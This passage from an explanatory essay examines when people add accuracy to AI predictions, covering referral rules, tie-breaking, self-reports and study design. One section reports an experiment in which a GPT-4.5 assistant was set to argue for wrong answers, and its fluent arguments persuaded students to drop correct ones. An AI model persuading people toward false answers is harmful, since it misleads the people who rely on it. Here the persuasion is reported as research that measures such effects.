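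But these people scored about 55% unaided, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four colours. In Li and Steyvers's mathematical model, a person who performs at chance should always follow the AI, so informative confidence makes no difference.

The result may not carry over to tasks with two answers for another reason. When a model is probably wrong about which of four colours is most common, a person can still help choose among the other three. But if the task is to choose between two restaurants and the model's choice is probably wrong, the other is probably right, so there is no need to ask a person.

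For the same reason, a model with accurate probabilities never gives its chosen restaurant a probability below 50%. A person who is right 54.7% of the time, regardless of the model's confidence, should decide only when that probability is below 54.7%. If a fifth of the pairs fall in that range and the model is right on 52% of them, letting the person decide those pairs would raise overall accuracy by about half a percentage point.

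Outside knowledge can be worth much more. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema, when an observer knows he has just broken his leg. Similarly, someone local might know that a restaurant's chef has left since the last review. The model can't get this from the text, and one such fact can justify overruling a very accurate prediction.

People may see broken legs where there are none. Suppose a diner has decisive knowledge about 3 pairs in 100 and is right on 95% of them, compared with 60% for the model. Overruling the model on those pairs alone adds about 1 point of accuracy. Suppose the diner also overrules it on 7 other pairs because of meaningless rumours, and is right on 54.7% of those instead of the model's 85.5%. Those extra changes lose about 2 points, so overall accuracy falls by about 1 point even though the diner has real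 knowledge that the model lacks.

An AI can also limit how far people stray from its advice. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about fighting a spreading wildfire. The AI scored every possible move, and players could choose only from moves that scored close to the best one. An algorithm searched for the cut-off that gave the best results.

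This system blocked moves the AI considered bad, but players could use their own judgement to choose among the rest. They did about 30% better than players on their own and more than 2% better than the AI alone. This is rare evidence of people improving on a much stronger AI.

Players of the game made many choices in a row and didn't have to predict an uncertain outcome from a text. With only two answers, the same method would show the person either one answer or both, so the model would in effect decide the pairs where its confidence was high and leave the rest to the person.

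Finally, people may know which cases they can judge. But they are worth following over the model only if they are more accurate than it on those cases, not just more accurate than they usually are. On BrainBench, even the neuroscientists who claimed the most expertise scored well below the models' average. The SciPredict experts come closer, because they were usually right on the questions they rated most feasible. But models also did better on those questions, so this doesn't prove that the experts should have decided them.

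If the person and the model both give a probability for each case, one can combine them by adding their log odds. Suppose a neuroscientist is 75% sure of one result and a model is 60% sure of the opposite, and both figures are accurate. Their log odds are 1.10 and 0.41 in opposite directions, so the combination favors the neuroscientist's answer, with about a 67% chance of being right. A team like this can beat the model even if the people in it are less accurate overall, because their opinion counts only when they have a reason for confidence.

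BrainBench looks suited to this method, since the neuroscientists were more often right when they felt confident, and different items were difficult for them and for the models. The restaurant readers probably had much less to contribute, because people in Hsu and Tan's survey showed no sign of knowing which summaries were helping them.

### A second person to break ties

A fixed rule can combine answers even when nobody knows how confident to be. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that needs only yes-or-no decisions. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer is final; otherwise, a second person decides.

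This is the same as a majority vote among two people and an AI, except that the second person works only when needed. If people are right with probability h and the AI with probability m, and all errors are independent, the accuracy is:

accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong and both people are right. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong and the second person agrees with the AI.

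With people at 55% accuracy and the AI at 85%, the rule is right about 72% of the time. That is much better than one person or a majority vote of three people (about 57%), but 13 points worse than the AI alone.

All of that loss comes from the disagreements, about 47% of cases. The AI is right in 82% of them, but the rule gives the decision to a second person who is right only 55% of the time. With people of this accuracy, the rule can beat the AI only if the AI is right in fewer than about 60% of all cases.

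The rule works better when people and the AI are both fairly good and about equally accurate. If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 78%, the rule is right 85.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% for a majority vote of three people.

Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six existing sets of human and AI judgements. Two were about skin cancer, two about forecasting world events, one about fake videos and one about whether defendants would be arrested again. The rule was more accurate than a majority vote of three people in all six, with gains ranging from 2.3 percentage points for rearrests to 10.4 points for one of the skin cancer sets. It also needed 28–44% fewer human judgements. But the AI alone was more accurate than the rule in every set.

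This was true even for rearrests, where the AI was only slightly better than people. One reason is that people and AI tended to make some of the same mistakes, so a second opinion could correct fewer of them.

The rule is therefore a good replacement for a panel of people, but not for a more accurate AI. Its results also come from combining answers people had already given. A real second person who knew they were settling a disagreement might look more carefully or simply side with the AI.

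A market is another way to combine opinions. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026), researchers and computer programs traded contracts on whether 30 published findings, five from each of six fields, would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. The final price, between $0 and $1, served as the market's probability estimate. The programs had learned from 402 earlier replications, and the researchers could read the papers.

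On average across the fields, the final price differed from the outcome by 0.45 in mixed markets and 0.47 in markets with only programs. Mixed markets did better in four fields and worse in marketing and education. Three fields also had markets with only people, which had the lowest average error in those fields, at 0.44.

We can't tell from these numbers what people add to a strong model, because the programs were weak. They predicted that all 30 findings would replicate, but only 17 did. The mixed markets were on the right side of 50 cents for 16. Pricing every contract at $1 would have given an average error of 0.43, lower than that of either the programs or the mixed markets. With only five findings per field, the differences between fields could easily be luck.

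### Who should decide

The restaurant figures give a rough comparison of ways to divide the work. Hsu and Tan measured the first and last scores in the table. The others are calculations that assume people are right 54.7% of the time, whatever the model's output.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human judgements per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A person who sees selected sentences | 54.7% | 100 |
| A person and the model, with a second person to break ties | 72% | 147 |
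| A person who sees the model's answer, follows it on a random three quarters of pairs and uses their own judgement on the rest | 78% | 100 |
| The model, which refers the fifth of pairs it is least sure about | 84% | 20 |
| The model alone | 85.5% | 0 |

Accuracy falls as people get more say in the decision. In Lai and Tan's experiment, every group that saw the model's answer was much less accurate than the model, which fits the assumption that people follow a shown answer only part of the time.

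The referral calculation assumes that the model would be right on 60% of the pairs it refers. Sending those pairs to a person who is right 54.7% of the time lowers overall accuracy by about 1 point. Unlike the other arrangements, though, referral has the person judge 20 pairs instead of 100, so they can spend five times as long on each, perhaps reading all the reviews or asking somebody who has eaten there recently. If this raised their accuracy on the referred pairs to 70%, the total would rise to 87.5%, above the model alone.

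Breaking ties also sends only some cases to a second person, but when the first person is near chance, it sends nearly half of the pairs, and the model is already right on most of them. It would be better to refer cases where the model is uncertain, provided that its uncertainty reliably indicates error.

AI-selected evidence could be most useful on the pairs a model refers to people. There, it only has to raise readers' accuracy above the model's, which in the example is 60% on those pairs instead of 85.5%. DecSum's readers didn't reach even 60%, and pairs that are hard for the model may also be harder than average for people. Still, this target is more realistic, and none of the experiments described so far has tested it.

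If accuracy on typical cases is all that matters, the model should decide alone unless someone can show that people improve the result. This argument is strongest for low-stakes predictions with quick feedback, such as restaurant recommendations.

### Keeping a person who adds no accuracy

There are reasons besides accuracy to involve people. Ferrario and colleagues object that the usual test of complementarity ignores fairness and accountability. A human-AI pair could pass the test while making more mistakes about one group of people than another, or could pass only because both partners perform terribly alone and slightly better together. The test also relies on past cases with known outcomes, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI about the next patient.

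Berger and colleagues defend their rule partly on the grounds that people want a human to take responsibility for decisions about their health or freedom, and that laws such as the EU's AI Act require accountability. Under their rule, every final decision has at least one person's approval. A court may reasonably accept some loss of accuracy in return.

People also have to decide which mistakes are worse. A hospital may accept many false alarms to avoid missing a cancer, while an investor may prefer missing some good opportunities to making bad investments. An AI's probabilities don't settle this, but people can decide it without judging every case. Berger and colleagues point out that an organisation can choose the probability at which the AI counts a case as positive. A hospital could set that threshold once, after properly discussing its priorities, and let the AI apply it.

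Accountability is harder to provide this way, because it seems to require a person who could have decided otherwise, and someone near chance can't make an informed choice to overrule the AI. Suppose a reviewer who is right 55% of the time checks 100 answers from an AI that is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the reviewer will object to about 8 of the 15 wrong answers and 38 of the 85 right ones. A manager who acts on these objections will make the results much worse, and one who ignores them leaves the reviewer with no influence on the decisions.

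In that situation, the reviewer's signature can mislead. A patient or defendant may think a competent person has checked the decision, and the organisation may be less careful about the AI because it expects the reviewer to catch errors. If something goes wrong, the reviewer may take the blame for a mistake they had no realistic chance of noticing. It would be more honest to say that the AI decides, and to hold responsible the people who chose it and set its rules.

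*Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 experiment by Liu and others on three difficult tasks, in which people with AI did no better than the AI alone, even on cases unlike those it had learned from. This weakens another argument for keeping people involved, that they could help when conditions change. The argument is still plausible, because a model that learned from old reviews may fail when fake reviewers change their methods, and a person might notice that something looks wrong.

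People can detect such a change without judging single cases well, as long as they eventually learn the outcomes. If a model's accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, it will get about 150 of the next 200 cases right instead of 170. That shortfall is about four times the standard deviation expected from luck, so anyone who keeps count would almost certainly notice. The main difficulty is delay, since each restaurant's outcome is known only after another forty reviews, and the model may make many bad predictions before the drop shows up in the count.

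## Self-reports against measured accuracy: telling real help from felt help

Most people judge a model's help by how useful it feels, without counting right and wrong answers. That feeling is unreliable on tasks where they score near chance.

### Why a small improvement is hard to feel

Suppose two people each judge ten pairs of restaurants. One has useful evidence and is right 55% of the time in the long run, while the other guesses. The person with the evidence will get the higher score only about half the time, and the lower score about a third of the time. Even after 100 pairs each, the guesser will be ahead about one time in five. So even people who learn every result can easily misjudge whether help is useful.

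People usually don't learn how an AI's advice turned out. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that people mostly ask AI systems about things they don't already know, which makes it hard for them to spot mistakes. The results of financial or career advice may come much later and depend on many other things, and some questions never get a definite answer.

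To test how much feedback matters, Jones and colleagues gave psychology students 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability. Alone, the students were right 49% of the time. They then discussed five of the questions with a GPT-4.5 assistant that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. On the first four questions, the assistant was always right for some students and always wrong for others. On the fifth, which the student had felt unsure about, the assistant always argued against the student's answer.

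When students saw the correct answer after each conversation, 95% of those whose assistant had been right four times in a row adopted its fifth answer, compared with 61% of those whose assistant had been wrong all four times. In a second experiment without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

In the experiment with feedback, talking to the assistant raised students' average confidence on the fifth question from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The assistant was right on only about half of these questions, so following it blindly couldn't make students more accurate.

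Fluent text seems to be part of the reason. In a third experiment, the assistant argued against answers that students had confidently gotten right. Conversations changed 42% of these answers, compared with 17% for a bare message that stated the wrong answer. There was no sound reason to switch, so the extra persuasion must have come from how the assistant argued.

Students were better at telling the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones when they knew something about the question. They had felt sure about the first question they discussed. When the assistant disagreed with them on it, 84% adopted its answer if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, the first two experiments found no such difference. People whose accuracy is near chance are usually like the students on the fifth question, because they don't know enough to spot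 a bad argument.

### What people report about AI help

People also tend to overestimate how well they do with AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people who said they were 100% confident scored only about 45% with a language model, compared with 35% without one. In the first of two experiments in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), access to a language model raised scores on logic problems from a law school admission test by about 3 points, but people overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

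People also overestimate how much time AI saves them. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports that 1,237 people expected AI to speed up simple tasks, but they took about as long with it as without it. They did report less effort, which is a benefit in itself. However, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found in three studies with 2,691 people that participants overestimated both the time and the effort AI saved.

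Self-reports can also fail to reflect help that works. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people who saw an AI's decision with an explanation of its confidence scored 82.5%, significantly higher than the 78.0% scored by people without AI. But the study's groups didn't differ significantly in how well they said they understood the AI.

### When people prefer the less useful help

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared ratings with performance. They showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

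In one experiment, 102 people made the decision themselves. Those without AI were right 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy to 68%, and seeing the answer with an explanation raised it to 74%, about as accurate as the AI alone.

Most people who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the ingredient lists (63%), trusted them more (65%) and found them more helpful (68%). When the AI was right, the two kinds worked about equally well. When it was wrong, people were right 63% of the time when shown similar meals but only 48% when shown ingredient lists. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the explanation that made errors harder to catch.

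Researchers sometimes replace real decisions with a stand-in task, such as predicting what the AI will say. Buçinca and colleagues tried this with another 183 people, who saw the true fat content and the explanation, then predicted the AI's decision. This time, 62% preferred the similar meals. People predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation, so the task did not reveal that one was better for catching errors.

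Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation in the stand-in task but can skip it and accept the answer when making a real decision. The way researchers ask can also change the result. When 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, probably because talking made them pay attention to the explanations.

### More convincing, but no more accurate

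Language models can now write explanations that are much more persuasive than a list of the factors behind a prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help people make decisions. The 320 participants judged either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

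Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones.

Marusich and colleagues also counted how many people were more accurate than the AI on the 20 cases they judged.

| What people saw | Beat the AI, out of 80 |
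|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 24 |
| Neutral explanation | 25 |
| Persuasive explanation | 18 |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | 19 |

The differences are not significant. Of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction, 24 beat the AI, but as with the fake reviews, this takes very little skill. GPT-4o was right on roughly 70% of the cases, so a person who overrode it on one random case would beat it about 30% of the time, or 24 times out of 80.

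Experience doesn't necessarily protect people from a convincing explanation. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI was right in 80% of the cases. Across all conditions, the tutors scored 71.2% and the others 74.7%, mainly because the tutors rejected more of the AI's correct answers. Neither group scored far above the 65% they would have got by always answering "effective".

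Adding written reasons to the AI's answer made people more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't significantly improve their accuracy. It also raised the average time per case from about 6 seconds to about 11.

### Evidence without an answer

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested selected evidence on cases where an AI fact-checker was unsure. Paid raters, who could search the web, checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was lowest. Unaided raters did better than the AI on those 280.

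Nine groups of raters then got different parts of the AI's output, and a tenth got no help. On the 280 sentences, the only help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023) was a combination of search results and quotations that the AI had picked from web pages, shown without its reasoning or answer.

The table shows why it helps to score cases separately by whether the AI was right. For people without help, the columns refer to the answer the AI would have given.

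| Who judged, and with what help | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters, no help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Raters, selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Tutors, no help | 74.9% | 48.4% |
| Tutors, AI's answer | 79.4% | 34.0% |
| Tutors, AI's answer and reasons | 84.4% | 25.0% |

The evidence helped raters when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The tutors did better when the AI was right but much worse when it was wrong. The tasks differ, but Jain and colleagues found the same pattern among those of their own raters who saw the AI's reasoning and answer as well as its evidence. These raters were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

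Jain and colleagues then let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and used a majority vote of raters for the other 280. Across all sentences, this combination was 89.3% accurate with unaided raters and 91.3% accurate with raters who saw the evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Adding raters therefore improved accuracy even though they were less accurate than the AI overall, which is rare.

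How much the evidence helped is less certain, because the unaided raters had worked in an earlier round and raters improved with practice. In a later round, unaided raters brought the total to 90.3%, so practice may explain about half of the 2-point gain. Selected evidence no longer helped in that round, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made raters less accurate. The raters were also well above chance without help, and the web often contains the answer to a factual question, whereas nobody can look up a restaurant's future rating.

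### A five-arm test

A sound test of a new evidence selector needs five arms, meaning five ways of judging the same cases. For the restaurants, they would be:

- people who read all ten reviews of each restaurant, with no help from a model
- people who read random sentences of the same total length as the selection
- people who read the sentences the model selected
- people who see the model's answer
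- the model alone

The study should randomly assign people to the first four arms and run all four at the same time, so that practice can't give one of them an advantage.

| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Random sentences and all reviews | The effect of reading less |
| Selected and random sentences | What the model's choice of sentences adds |
| Selected sentences and all reviews | Whether the selection is better than reading everything |
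| Shown answer and selected sentences | What it costs to withhold the answer |
| Model alone and shown answer | What people lose or gain by overruling the model |

The random sentences serve as a placebo, like the random highlights in the fake-review experiment. Without them, a selector could get credit for an improvement that comes entirely from shorter text.

Researchers should report accuracy separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong, even in the arms where nobody sees its answer. Suppose people score 50% with random sentences and 55% with selected ones, and the model is right on 85.5% of the pairs. If the selection helps people read better, they might score about 55% on both kinds of case. If they are only picking up hints of the model's answer, they will score about 57% when it is right and 43% when it is wrong. Both patterns give the same overall score, but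 in the second people have gained only weak information about the model's answer.

The random-sentence group is the baseline for this comparison, because cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for people. When the AI was wrong and gave reasons, the tutors were wrong 75% of the time, but they were wrong on 52% of such cases even without AI. Counting all these mistakes as over-reliance would exaggerate the harm.

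Whether to give people feedback during the test depends on whether they will get it in real use. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that a test with immediate feedback would make people look much better at judging a model than they usually are. It is also worth asking people how useful the help was, as long as their answers are reported separately from their measured accuracy.

### How many judgements it takes

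Small differences near chance take a lot of data to detect. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level, meaning the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference.

To tell an accuracy of p from 50%, the number of independent judgements needed is approximately:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

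The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For DecSum's 54.7%, n is about 890.

Comparing two groups takes more, because both scores are uncertain. If their true accuracies are p₁ and p₂, each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

People scored 50.7% with random sentences. Reliably distinguishing a score of 54.7% from that takes about 2,440 judgements per arm, roughly four times the 600 that Hsu and Tan collected. With 600 per arm, a true difference of 4 points would be statistically significant only about 28% of the time. A measured difference would have to be at least 5.6 points to be significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the true difference.

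These figures assume that every judgement is independent. In practice, some people read more carefully than others, so one person's ten answers carry less information than single answers from ten people. If each person makes m judgements and the correlation between them is ρ, the total has to be multiplied by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each person makes ten judgements and the correlation between judgements by the same person is 0.05, the design effect is 1.45. The comparison with random sentences then needs about 3,540 judgements per arm, or 354 people. If each person judged 50 pairs instead, the design effect would be 3.45, and each arm would need about 8,400 judgements from 168 people.

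People who judge the same pair share mistakes, so adding new pairs is better than having more people judge the old ones. Spreading 3,540 judgements over all 1,028 of Hsu and Tan's eligible pairs would mean only three or four people per pair.

About 510 of the 3,540 judgements would fall on pairs that the model gets wrong. On those pairs, the margin of error for the difference between selected and random sentences would be about 6 points. In the example above, better reading would put the selected-sentence group 5 points ahead of the random-sentence group, and following hints would put it 7 points behind. The test could therefore distinguish these explanations, though it would not measure either effect precisely.

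Such a test is affordable. At Hsu and Tan's rates, paying 354 people to read short selections would cost about $600. Reading all the reviews for ten pairs would take each person around 100 minutes, so that arm would cost about $6,000. The shown-answer arm can be small, because distinguishing 55% accuracy from 70% takes about 160 independent judgements per arm.

### Common errors and how to spot them

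One common error, which also weakens the case for DecSum, is to test each method's accuracy against chance (50%) but not against the accuracy of the other methods. With 890 judgements per method, 53.5% is significantly above chance and 53.0% is not, but a difference of half a point is far too small to show that one method is better.

Picking the best of several methods can also make useless help look effective. A warning sign is a study that tests many variants, finds one winner, and doesn't retest it on new cases. If researchers tried ten useless selectors with 600 judgements each, the best would score about 53% on average, and there would be about a 22% chance that at least one scored significantly above 50%. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help. If none had worked, the chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.023 would have been roughly 19%, treating the comparisons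 as independent. They also used the same set of sentences both to choose the confidence threshold for sending a sentence to people and to report their results.

A model's training data may also include the outcomes. Yelp's data are public, so a current language model might have memorized how well a restaurant did later. It could then pick sentences that point to the right answer, which it couldn't do in the same way for a new restaurant. One sign of this is that the model does much better on old cases than on cases whose outcomes came after its training. Another is that it does well when given only the restaurants' names, although names can also be legitimate clues. The safest remedy is to use only outcomes that did not exist when the model was trained, as Vivalt did with economics papers.

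Finally, counting agreement with the model as understanding is a mistake. The warning sign is that people follow the model more often, and the increase is about the same whether the model is right or wrong.

Researchers can test a claim that people learned something by taking the help away. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) did this with a board game in which players try to hold as many of 64 discs as possible. Players held an average of 27.3 discs with AI and 21.5 without it. In rounds without AI, the players who had used it held only 0.25 more discs than the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who had done best with AI also tended to do worse once it was gone.
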